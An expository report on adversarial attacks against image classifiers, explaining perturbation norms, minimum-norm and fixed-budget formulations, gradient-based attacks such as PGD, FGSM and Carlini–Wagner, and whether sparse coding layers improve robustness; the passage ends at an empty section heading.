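# Local and global optimisation in adversarial attacks on image classifiers

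## What is an adversarial attack looking for?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes a picture slightly so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. The classifiers concerned are neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers that training fits to labelled pictures. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered pictures adversarial examples and found that very small alterations are enough. They made AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, label pictures of various objects as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit picture.

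The direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size, and an attack is mainly a search for the right direction. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.063 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of strength 1.0, about sixteen times as large, left the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly.

### Pictures as points

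A computer stores a greyscale picture as one number per pixel and a colour picture as three. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales each number to lie between 0 and 1 and treats the picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A digit from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, measures 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a point in 784 dimensions. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528.

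On this view a classifier is a function that takes a point and returns a list of scores, one per class. The class with the highest score supplies the label. (Engineers call the raw scores logits; a last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that sum to one and leaves their order alone.)

A perturbation, written δ, is what the attacker adds: the picture x becomes x + δ, and δ is the arrow from the old point to the new one. A norm gives this arrow a size. The L2 norm is its ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. Some attacks use L0, which merely counts the pixels that differ. Norms can disagree badly, as two perturbations of an MNIST digit show:

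| Norm | One pixel changes by 0.5 | All 784 pixels change by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.5 | 15.68 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| L-infinity | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The two perturbations are nearly the same size under L2. Under L-infinity the first is 25 times as large as the second, while under L1 the second is about 31 times as large as the first. "The smallest perturbation" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a norm. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm perfectly matches human judgements of similarity, but norms are useful because they make the question exact.

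The remaining terms are easiest to grasp on a toy classifier with two classes and pictures of only two pixels. The margin of a picture is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Suppose that for pictures of the first class the margin is

m(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.

The picture (0.6, 0.3) has margin 1, so the classifier labels it correctly. If the margin were below zero, the label would be wrong. The decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2 in this example.

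The gradient lists how fast the output changes with each pixel. In the toy example it is (3, 4) everywhere, so a tiny increase in the second pixel raises the margin by four times that amount. A response contour is the set of pictures that give the same output value. The line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 3 is the contour through our picture, and the decision boundary is the contour at zero. *Response geometry explains adversarial robustness*, an essay on the shape of neurons' responses, compares contours to the elevation lines on a topographic map. Height stays the same along a line, and the gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the lines.

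The attacker lowers the margin fastest by moving against its gradient. From (0.6, 0.3) this leads to the nearest boundary point in L2, (0.48, 0.14), at a distance of 0.2. Under L-infinity the best perturbation lowers both pixels by one seventh, about 0.143, while under L1 it lowers only the second pixel, by 0.25. A picture exactly on the boundary is a tie, so a successful attack must go slightly further. The toy example is easy because its contours are straight, parallel and evenly spaced, which a real network's need not be.

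### Two statements of the problem

The minimum-norm form asks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. In the notation of Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, slightly simplified, it reads:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) < 0 and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

Here d is the number of coordinates, and the last condition keeps every pixel within the valid range for an image. The solution is the minimal perturbation, which is zero if the network already mislabels x. This version is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. Szegedy and colleagues had posed a targeted version, in which the attacker picks the wrong label in advance.

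The fixed-budget form sets a limit ε on the size and asks how much damage fits inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the core of their method for training sturdier networks:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

The letter y stands for the correct label and L for a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. The standard method for this problem is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves the picture a little in a direction that raises the loss. If the picture has left the allowed set, the attack moves it back to the nearest allowed point. Under L-infinity, the step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel moves up or down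 by the same amount.

The benchmark *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) derives both forms from one problem with two conflicting aims, causing a confident mistake and keeping the perturbation small. A fixed-budget attack limits the size of the perturbation and searches within that limit for a confident mistake, while a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake.

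Solving either problem exactly would also solve the other. Let M(ε) be the lowest margin that any perturbation of size ε or less can reach. M(ε) never rises as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. The minimal perturbation has the size at which M(ε) crosses zero. In the toy example with the L2 norm, M(ε) = 1 − 5ε as long as the pixels stay in range. A budget of 0.1 leaves a margin of 0.5, so the attack fails. The margin reaches zero at a budget of 0.2, the distance found above. An attacker can approximate this crossing by bisection, testing the budget at the middle of an interval and keeping the half that contains the crossing. Ten halvings narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its starting length.

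This argument depends on two conditions. First, the loss must be the margin with its sign reversed, or something equivalent. With more than two classes, cross-entropy is not quite equivalent. If a ten-class network gives an image probability 0.11 for the correct class and about 0.099 for each of the others, the loss is 2.2 and the label is right. If it gives 0.49 for the correct class and 0.51 for a single rival, the loss is only 0.7 but the label is wrong. Second, the attacker must find the best perturbation at every budget. If a search fails at a budget where success was possible, the halving moves to larger budgets and the resulting distance is too large.

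Converting in the opposite direction, from minimal distances to robust accuracy, takes almost no computation. Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of test pictures that the network still labels correctly under attack. Once the attacker knows each picture's minimal distance, this is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly before the attack and whose distance exceeds the budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that one run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget, while a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each budget or a binary search for each picture. The attack of Pintor and colleagues searches over budgets within a single run. It raises the budget ε while the picture still has the right label, lowers it when the label is wrong, and takes a projected gradient step each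 time.

### Local optimum, global optimum and basin

No formula solves either problem when the classifier is a deep network, so attackers search step by step, and a search can stop before it finds the best solution. A local optimum is a solution that no small change improves. The global optimum is the best solution anywhere. In the minimum-norm problem, the global optimum is the minimal perturbation, though two different perturbations may share the smallest norm.

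A picture may have two separate regions of wrong labels near it, one at distance 1.0 and the other at distance 0.6. A search that enters the farther region will move along its boundary, shortening the perturbation until no small shift makes it any shorter. Pintor and colleagues describe the stopping point for their own attack as a point on the boundary where the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the norm point in opposite directions. The search has then found a perturbation of size 1.0, and nothing in the immediate surroundings indicates that one of size 0.6 exists.

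The basin of a local optimum is the set of starting points from which a given search ends at that optimum. It depends on the search as much as on the network, since larger steps may cross a barrier that stops smaller ones. To reach a different optimum, an attacker can restart from another point, usually the original picture plus random noise. Mądry and colleagues did this on a large scale and found many distinct local maxima of the loss, spread widely around the same picture.

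### What counts as cheap

*Response geometry explains adversarial robustness* uses a mountain to illustrate the difference between local and global optimisation. The steepest way up from where a climber stands may be a poor choice if a short detour leads to a cliff. The paper describes reaching the goal "with fewer steps". Steps matter to a climber, but an attacker submits only the final image, and the norm measures the difference between that image and the original, regardless of the path the search took. For example, a search that moves 0.3 in one direction and then 0.4 at right angles to it has travelled 0.7, but its L2 perturbation is 0.5.

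This report compares attacks by the size of their final perturbation, where smaller is better, and considers computation separately. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measures computation by counting forward passes through the network, which compute the scores, and backward passes, which compute the gradient. Ten thousand restarts might shrink the perturbation by only a hundredth while using far more computation. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is attacking and why.

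How an attack searches also depends on what the attacker can see. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the network's internals. Such an attacker can compute the gradient with respect to every pixel in one backward pass. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and read the outputs. If the outputs include scores, the attack is score-based, and the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the picture slightly and measuring how the scores change. Changing the coordinates of a CIFAR-10 picture one at a time would take 3,072 extra forward passes for a single gradient, so practical methods use rougher estimates. NIST reports that recent successful attacks typically use under 1,000 queries in total. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label and has to use it to search along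 the decision boundary. A white-box attacker can also do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should never do worse, which is why tests of robustness mostly assume them.

### What success and failure prove

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the minimal perturbation. Anyone can check this bound by running the altered picture through the network, confirming the wrong label and measuring the perturbation. Some upper bounds need no search. An L-infinity budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier can label better than by guessing. For MNIST, Carlini and colleagues note that the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar picture with a different label is below 9. If the network labels that other picture correctly, replacing the digit with it already satisfies the formula. The adversarial digits of Szegedy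 and colleagues were much closer to the originals, with a distortion of 0.063 per pixel, which over 784 pixels is an L2 distance of about 1.8.

A failed attack does not prove that there is no mislabelled picture within the budget. There may be none, but the search may also have ended in the wrong basin, run out of steps, or contained a programming error. Random trials are an especially weak test. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the fault. A directed search does much better, but when it fails, a mislabelled picture may still exist. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that we cannot tell which from the figure alone.

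An attack can therefore overestimate the distance to the nearest mislabelled picture but never underestimate it, so the robust accuracy measured with it is at least as high as the true robust accuracy on the same pictures. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation for each picture can only bring the estimated distance down towards the true one, and no number of attacks can show how large the remaining gap is. That requires a proof that no closer mislabelled picture exists. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses a proof procedure to search for the true minimum, with the smallest perturbation found by an attack as the upper end of the search interval.

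## Why does the steepest direction run perpendicular to response contours?

The toy classifier's margin has the gradient (3, 4), and its contours are the lines along which 3x₁ + 4x₂ stays constant. To stay on such a line, a picture that gains 4 units in the first pixel must lose 3 in the second, so the line runs in the direction (4, −3). Two arrows are perpendicular when their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is zero. Here it is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so the gradient is perpendicular to the contour. The same is true at each point of a curved contour, although the gradient's direction then varies from point to point.

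### Along a contour the output stays constant

Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, prove the general case with the chain rule of calculus. Let γ(t) be a path that stays on one contour of an output f, with t as time. The output has the same value c all along the path:

f(γ(t)) = c

Its rate of change is therefore zero. By the chain rule, that rate is the dot product of the gradient ∇f and the path's velocity γ′(t):

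∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t) = 0

The velocity points along the contour, and the argument works for any path on the contour, so the gradient is perpendicular to every direction in which the contour runs. For example, the contours of f = x₁² + x₂² are circles. At (0.6, 0.8) the gradient is (1.2, 1.6) and the circle runs in the direction (−0.8, 0.6), so their dot product is −0.96 + 0.96 = 0.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the contour through it has 783 dimensions. To a first approximation, an attacker can move the image in 783 independent directions without changing the output. Only one direction and its opposite are perpendicular to all of these.

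The proof holds only where the gradient exists and is not zero. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) gives the general condition that a contour is a smooth surface with one dimension fewer than the space, unless its value is critical, as at a peak or a saddle, where it may shrink to isolated points. Many networks use rectified units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The output of these networks consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. There is no single gradient on a crease, but a search hardly ever lands exactly on a crease.

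A contour may consist of several separate pieces. Wang and Ponce used an image generator and a measure of perceptual distance to search for images that produced equal responses in units of a 50-layer image network. Searches from random starts found images much farther from a given response peak than searches that began at the peak, which suggests that the contours had disconnected parts. Around a single peak in the penultimate layer, the farthest image on a contour was on average only 1.77 times as far from the peak as the nearest, so these contours were fairly round. The steepest direction is still perpendicular to each piece, because the proof uses only the immediate neighbourhood of a point.

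### The best small step

The chain rule shows which directions gain nothing. To find the direction that gains most, write the output after a step δ as a first-order Taylor expansion:

f(x + δ) = f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ + remainder

The remainder shrinks with the square of the step's length, so for a short step the dot product decides the outcome. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that product:

∇f(x) · δ ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖ ‖δ‖

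Here both norms are L2. The two sides are equal only when δ points the same way as the gradient. So among all small steps of a given Euclidean length, a step along the gradient raises the output most, and a step in the opposite direction lowers it most.

A step at an angle θ to the gradient achieves cos θ times the maximum gain. A step 10 degrees off loses about 1.5 per cent of that gain and one 60 degrees off loses half, so an attacker does not need the exact direction. A random direction does far worse, because in 784 dimensions its cosine with the gradient is typically about 1/√784, or 1/28, and it is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way. This largely explains why random noise harmed digit classification so much less than adversarial changes of a fraction of its strength.

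How short the step must be depends on how quickly the gradient changes. If the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance, the linear formula's error for a step of length r is at most Kr²/2. With a gradient of length 3.16 and K = 10, the formula gives a gain of 0.0316 for a step of 0.01, with an error of at most 0.0005. For a step of 1 it gives a gain of 3.16, but the error could be as large as 5, so the formula is nearly useless. Over such distances another direction can increase the response more, for instance because the contours are more closely spaced there. In a network of rectified units, the linear formula is exact until the step crosses a crease, where a unit switches on or off.

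### Each norm has its own steepest direction

Cauchy–Schwarz compares steps of equal Euclidean length, and an attacker who measures perturbations differently gets a different answer. If the gradient is (3, 1), the best steps of size 1 for raising a linear output are:

| Norm | Best step | Gain | Angle from the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.95, 0.32) | 3.16 | 0° |
| L-infinity | (1, 1) | 4 | about 27° |
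| L1 | (1, 0) | 3 | about 18° |

Under L-infinity, each pixel has its own limit, and changing one pixel less does not let another change more. The best step therefore moves every pixel by the full amount in the direction of its gradient entry's sign, and the gain is the step size times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Under L1, the limit applies to the total change across all pixels. A unit of change uses up the same amount of that limit at any pixel, so the best step puts all of the change into the pixel with the largest absolute gradient entry, or into any of them if several tie.

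The step (1, 1) has a Euclidean length of 1.41, so the gains in the table do not show that L-infinity is the easiest norm for the attacker. Per unit of length, this step gains 2.83, less than the gradient step's 3.16. The steepest direction is perpendicular to the contour only when lengths and angles come from the same Euclidean scale, so the right angle also depends on the scale used for each pixel. If someone records the second pixel on a scale ten times as fine, the gradient becomes (3, 0.1), and following it changes the original pixels in the ratio 3 to 0.01 instead of 3 to 1.

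In two dimensions, the L-infinity step is never more than 45 degrees from the gradient, but with many pixels the angle can be larger. If the gradient's entries followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the angle would be about 37 degrees. If one of 784 entries were far larger than all the others, the angle would be close to 88 degrees, and nearly all of the step's Euclidean length would come from changes to pixels that hardly matter.

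The number of pixels also affects the gain. Suppose all n gradient entries have absolute size m. A step of size 1 then gains nm under L-infinity, √n·m under L2 and m under L1. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so these gains are 784m, 28m and m. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the growth under L-infinity to argue that even a linear classifier is vulnerable when its inputs have enough dimensions. Many changes, each too small to notice, add up to a large change in the output.

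The valid range of pixel values can also rule out the ideal step. A black pixel cannot become darker, and most of the background in MNIST is black. For a very short L2 step, the attacker does best by setting to zero the gradient entries that would push pixels out of range and following the remaining gradient, which is generally no longer perpendicular to the contour.

### From the gradient to an attack

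The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues applies the L-infinity rule once. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel by the whole budget ε:

x′ = x + ε sign(∇L(x, y))

This step solves the fixed-budget problem exactly if the loss is linear. It is also exact for logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the pixels through a fixed increasing curve, because the sum is linear and the curve does not change which step is best. In telling threes from sevens, the step raised a logistic regression's error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent at ε = 0.25. For a deep network the step is only an approximation, though often a good one. At the same budget, it made a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassify 89.4 per cent of MNIST test digits.

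Goodfellow and colleagues also checked whether noise could replace the gradient during training. When they added or subtracted ε at random at each pixel of the training images, the network still misclassified 86.2 per cent of the attacked digits. When they trained on gradient-sign examples instead, the error fell to 17.9 per cent. They argue that noise helps less because zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed direction, so it seldom produces images on which the network is weak.

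Carlini and Wagner stress that the method is designed for speed, not for finding the smallest perturbation. It uses the entire budget even when a tenth would be enough, and it computes the gradient only once, at the original picture. PGD instead takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. It starts from the original picture or from a random point within the budget. Under L-infinity, each step is a small gradient-sign step, after which the attack reduces any pixel change larger than ε to ε. Under L2, each step has a fixed length along the gradient, and the attack shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer. In both cases, it then brings every pixel back into the valid range and repeats the process for a set number of steps.

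PGD handles the fixed-budget form under either norm, and the step that returns the perturbation to the allowed set matters as much as the gradient. Suppose an attacker wants to raise an output whose gradient with respect to two pixels is (3, 1) everywhere, within an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Sign steps of 0.1 reach the best corner, (0.3, 0.3), after three steps. An attacker who instead adds 0.05 times the raw gradient at each step first moves perpendicular to the contours, to (0.15, 0.05) and then (0.30, 0.10). The first pixel is then at its limit, so further steps change only the second. The search reaches the same corner after six steps, and the final perturbation is no longer perpendicular to the contours.

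The best-known attack of Carlini and Wagner serves the minimum-norm form under L2, and they built versions for L0 and L-infinity as well. It is targeted at a wrong class t. In the form that Paiton and colleagues used, it reads:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(Zᵢ − Zₜ, −κ), with x′ = ½(tanh w + 1)

The first term keeps the perturbation short. In the second, Zₜ is the score of the target class and Zᵢ is the highest score among the other classes. The penalty falls as Zₜ rises relative to Zᵢ, and stops falling once Zₜ leads by κ. The attacker varies w, which can take any value, and the tanh formula converts it into pixels between 0 and 1, so the search needs no clipping. An optimiser then follows the gradient of the whole sum. The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the perturbation's length. If c is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the perturbation may be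 longer than necessary, so the attacker tries several values. Szegedy and colleagues had already used a similar weighted sum and adjusted the weight by bisection.

When this search settles, the perturbation is perpendicular to the penalty contour on which it ends, provided that pixel limits do not interfere and the penalty is smooth. If it met the contour at a slant, the attacker could shorten it by moving its endpoint slightly along the contour without raising the penalty, so the search would not have settled. A single L2 gradient step is instead perpendicular to the contour on which it starts. The two directions are the same when the contours are straight and parallel, but can differ when they are curved.

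### Neurons with straight and bent contours

Paiton and colleagues used the right angle between the gradient and the response contours to predict the path of an attack on a single neuron. Most artificial neurons have a weight vector, a list with one number per pixel. The neuron takes the dot product of the weights and the image, then applies a fixed curve such as rectification, called a pointwise nonlinearity because it involves only that neuron. Any change to the image at right angles to the weight vector leaves the dot product and the response unchanged. The contours of such a neuron in the first layer are therefore straight and perpendicular to its weight vector, so a gradient attack that raises the response moves parallel to the weight vector throughout.

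Sparse coding networks behave differently. They explain an image as a sum of a few stored patterns, with the weight vectors as the patterns and the neurons' responses as the amounts. The responses minimise

½‖x − Φa‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

where the columns of Φ are the weight vectors and a lists the responses, none of which may be negative. The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the image, while the second charges λ for each unit of response and so keeps most neurons silent. Paiton and colleagues used a locally competitive algorithm (LCA), a network that finds these responses by letting neurons inhibit one another. Each neuron receives the dot product of its weights and the image. From this it subtracts every other active neuron's response times the overlap between the two weight vectors. It responds only by the amount that the result exceeds λ. Inhibition of this kind is common in the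 visual systems of animals, which was the authors' reason for studying it.

Inhibition between neurons bends the response contours. For example, two neurons with weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have an overlap of 0.6, and with λ set to 0.05, both respond to the picture (0.5, 0.25). While both respond, the first neuron's response is x₁ − 0.75x₂ − 0.031, so its gradient is (1, −0.75). An attack that follows this gradient lowers the second pixel as it raises the response, which moves the picture towards the first neuron's weight vector. At (0.8, 0.025) the second neuron stops responding, the gradient changes to (1, 0), and the attack continues parallel to that weight vector. Without inhibition, the attack would have moved in the direction (1, 0) from the start and left the second pixel at 0.25.

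Paiton and colleagues predicted this path for their networks, first towards the weight vector and then along it. The path requires contours that bend outwards, away from the origin, as the image departs from the neuron's preferred pattern. They measured the bending in networks trained on patches of natural scenes. For each of three network sizes, they tested 100 neurons, each on 600 two-dimensional planes through image space, with 900 images per plane. The contours bent outwards in nearly all the planes relevant to natural images, and the bending was strongest in the largest network, which had ten times as many neurons as pixels.

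The authors acknowledge that the prediction has limits. It covers attacks that follow one neuron's raw gradient to the edge of the allowed set, but attacks on classifiers seldom target a single neuron. Curved contours are also not unique to sparse coding, because networks with several layers of pointwise neurons can have them too. Still, one attack on a classifier with an LCA layer looked much as expected. It turned a 1 into an image that the network labelled 3 with 90 per cent confidence, and the image resembled both a 3 and the weight vector of a neuron involved. Early in the attack, the path crossed that neuron's contours at roughly a right angle in the plotted plane.

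### Did the sparse layer make the networks harder to fool?

Paiton and colleagues next compared whole classifiers on MNIST and on a greyscale, cropped version of CIFAR-10. The control networks used pointwise neurons throughout. The others had an LCA layer, trained without labels, as their first layer. The pairs had equal numbers of trainable weights and came in two-layer and three-layer versions, with different numbers of neurons in the first layer. All the networks correctly classified about 98 to 99 per cent of unaltered MNIST digits. On CIFAR-10, the LCA network in every pair was one to five percentage points less accurate than its control.

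For each of 10,000 test images, the attack picked a wrong class at random. It changed every pixel by 0.005 per step according to the sign of the gradient, for at most 500 steps, and stopped when the network gave the wrong class a confidence of 90 per cent. The attack had no limit on the size of the perturbation apart from the valid pixel range. The distance reported is the mean squared distance between the original and altered images, which is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixels.

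A stopping point set by a confidence threshold depends on the scale of the scores, because dividing them all by a constant changes the confidence without changing any label. If only two classes have an appreciable probability, 90 per cent confidence requires a gap of 2.2 between their scores. Halving the scores raises the required gap to 4.4 on the original scale. Paiton and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores so that confidence matched accuracy about equally well in both networks of each pair.

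In all but one of the comparisons, the attack needed a larger average distance on the network with the LCA layer. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and smaller with deeper classifiers on top. On MNIST, the altered digits also tended to look more like the target class, as expected from the geometry, but the authors saw no such resemblance on CIFAR-10. Adding neurons to the sparse layer increases the bending, so it should also increase the distances if bending protects a network, but it did not. The authors suspect that the layers were still too small.

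These distances are weak evidence that the sparse layer moved the nearest mislabelled image farther away. Each is an upper bound on the minimal perturbation, so the network with the larger measured distance may have the smaller true minimum. For example, if an attack finds distances of 1.5 for a sparse network and 1.2 for its control, the true minima could be 0.9 and 1.1. Inferring which network is more robust from these distances requires assuming that the attack overshoots by about the same amount on both, and a layer that changes the shape of the contours could easily make that assumption false.

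The attack's design adds to the doubt. Its sign steps suit L-infinity distance, but the comparison uses squared L2 distance. The attack does not pull the perturbation back towards the original image once the label has changed. The random target may not be the easiest wrong class to reach. Also, 90 per cent confidence lies beyond the decision boundary, and the authors say they did not assess where that boundary is. A larger distance might therefore mean that confidence rises more slowly past the boundary, or that the search took a less direct route.

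Paiton and colleagues were aware of part of the problem, so they inspected the gradients by hand in case the LCA layer was masking useful ones from the attack. They also ran the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner on the smaller two-layer MNIST pair. The LCA network again needed larger distances, and the overall result changed little. This makes it less likely that the result for that pair is merely an artefact of sign steps. But the L2 attack is also a gradient search, with at most 500 steps, and its results are also upper bounds.

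The geometric argument does not establish how large a perturbation an attack needs. *Response geometry explains adversarial robustness*, Paiton's essay on this work, points out that bent contours leave fewer images that would raise a neuron's response, so the attacker has fewer options. But the smaller region can still begin right next to the starting image, and the size of a minimal perturbation depends on the distance to the nearest of these images, not on how many there are. The paper itself states that its analysis does not directly address the size of perturbations.

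In the two-neuron example, whether inhibition appears to protect depends on whether the attack must reach a fixed response or raise the response by a fixed amount. From (0.5, 0.25), the attack must move 0.375 to bring the first neuron's response to 0.75. Without the second neuron, 0.30 would be enough, so inhibition appears to protect. But inhibition also lowers the starting response from 0.45 to 0.28. Raising the response by 0.47 takes a perturbation of 0.47 without inhibition and only 0.375 with it. The gradient has length 1.25 with inhibition and 1 without, so the inhibited neuron's contours are closer together as well as bent.

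Greater overlap strengthens both effects. For two neurons with unit-length weight vectors and overlap G, the gradient has length 1/√(1 − G²) while both respond, which reaches 2.3 at an overlap of 0.9. This is consistent with a proof cited in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that a sparse encoder trained with labels has bounded adversarial error, a guarantee that measured attack distances cannot provide. The bound depends on low mutual coherence, meaning that even the two most similar patterns in the dictionary overlap little. Without overlap, the neurons do not inhibit each other and their contours do not bend. At least in this simple case, the guarantee therefore depends on limiting the same overlap that bends the contours.

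### Later tests with full access

*LCANets* (2022) put a sparse coding layer in front of standard convolutional networks. The networks performed well on images with corruptions such as noise. The paper also tested them with white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the sparse coding layer, and describes these as the first on a convolutional network of this type. Contrary to earlier hypotheses, it found sparse coding layers "not very robust" to these attacks.

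In the conference slides for *LCANets*, Teti compares black-box and white-box attacks on UCF-101, a collection of video clips of human actions. The sparse networks were competitive with other robust designs under a black-box attack, but they were not robust under the white-box PGD attack of Mądry and colleagues. The good black-box result therefore gives little reason to think that misclassified inputs were far from the original clips.

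Teti lists the 2020 paper among earlier studies whose attacks had little or no knowledge of the sparse layer. That description fits poorly, because Paiton and colleagues attacked the LCA networks directly and checked the gradients. The two sets of results don't flatly contradict each other. The earlier experiment measured how large a perturbation an unlimited attack needed on small, fully connected networks, while the later one measured accuracy under fixed limits on perturbation size, on much larger networks. A sparse layer might increase the average perturbation needed and still leave most inputs vulnerable to a small one. But the later result counts against any general claim that inhibition between neurons is enough to make a classifier robust.

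Sparse layers may still be useful alongside other defences. *LCANets* reports that they made networks also trained on adversarial examples significantly more robust to both corruptions and attacks. *LCANets++* (2023) extends the design to several sparse layers and reports fewer errors on perturbed and attacked inputs, but its networks classify audio, so the results do not overturn the white-box findings on video.

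## When does the steepest direction miss a smaller perturbation?

The gradient is the best direction for a very short step, but an attack has to move a finite distance. In the mountain example of *Response geometry explains adversarial robustness*, a detour to the cliff reaches the same height over a shorter distance than the direct way up, because the contours are closer together at the cliff.

### The cliff and its limits

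The steepest direction can miss a smaller perturbation only when the slope varies along a contour, so that the climb is steeper at some other place of the same height. Suppose instead that the slope is the same everywhere on any one contour, though it may differ between contours. Every route from height −1 to height 0 passes through all the heights between, and the slope at each height limits how much the climber can gain per unit of distance. The gradient route gains this maximum all the way, so no other route is shorter. The steepest direction would therefore still be the best if an equally steep cliff ringed the whole mountain at one height.

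An attacker can pass through regions where the loss is lower, or go too far and come back, without adding to the size of the final perturbation, because the norm measures only the distance between the original image and the final one. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) uses this freedom. It starts from a misclassified image that may be far from the original, finds the decision boundary between the two by binary search, and then follows the boundary back towards the original.

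### Two rival scores

Suppose an attacker changes two pixels by a and b, so the original image is at the origin. The scores of two incorrect classes, relative to the correct class's score, are a − 1 and 4b − 2. The attack succeeds when the larger score reaches 0.

| Rival score | Gap to 0 at the origin | Length of gradient | Distance to its boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a − 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4b − 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

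At the origin the larger score is a − 1, and its gradient is (1, 0). With an L2 budget of 0.7, gradient ascent ends at (0.7, 0), where the larger score is still −0.3. The attack fails, although the perturbation (0, 0.5) is within the budget and would succeed.

The contour through the origin runs straight up to (0, 0.25), then turns left at a right angle. The slope is 1 beside the vertical part and 4 beside the horizontal part, where the cliff is. The best perturbation starts along this contour, at right angles to the gradient, so it gains nothing over the first 0.25 and then gains 4 per unit of distance.

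A random start can help. The score 4b − 2 is the larger one on about 28 per cent of the disc of radius 0.7, and a search that starts there climbs to (0, 0.7) and succeeds. A search that starts anywhere else in the disc ends at (0.7, 0). Successful starts are much rarer when an image has thousands of pixels.

### Two classes, or two pieces of one class

Suppose first that the scores belong to two different wrong classes. The gradient then follows the class with the smaller gap, which need not be the class with the nearer boundary. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) compares the gap to a remaining distance and the length of the gradient to a speed. When the scores are linear, the gap divided by the gradient's length is the exact L2 distance to each wrong class's boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already used this ratio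 in an attack that replaces the classifier with its linear approximation, jumps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. From the origin, it would choose the class at distance 2/4 over the one at distance 1/1 and reach (0, 0.5) in one jump.

An attacker can also search for each wrong class separately. The search for the second class has the gradient (0, 4) from the start, so it goes directly to the nearer boundary. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) proves that trying every class in turn always finds the best perturbation within a budget if the scores are linear and the allowed set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). A single linear score has no false peaks on such a set, but the largest of several linear scores is bowl-shaped, so a search for its maximum may stop at a lower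 peak on the edge of the set.

That paper's example has one dimension and three classes. One rival's score rises to the right but stays too low within the budget, while the other's rises to the left and overtakes the true class's score. PGD on the margin fails from half of all starting points. The paper also drew a million random linear classifiers of this type. Two random starts found a misclassified point in 96.16 per cent of the cases where one existed, and in 92.39 per cent when only one rival class was within reach, while searching class by class always found one.

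Now suppose that the same numbers describe a single wrong class. One rectified unit is enough to produce them:

max(a − 1, 4b − 2) = a − 1 + ReLU(4b − a − 1)

At the origin the unit's input is −1, so it outputs zero and contributes nothing to the gradient. Gradient ascent towards (0.7, 0) lowers that input to −1.7, farther from the point where the unit would switch on. Trying each class in turn no longer helps, because there is only one class to try. DeepFool computes a gap of 1 and a gradient of length 1, so it steps to (1, 0) and stops there, at twice the minimal distance. The proof for linear scores does not cover this case, and *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* acknowledges that one can construct non-linear cases in which the plain search on the margin does better than the search by class.

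### The condition at the nearest boundary point

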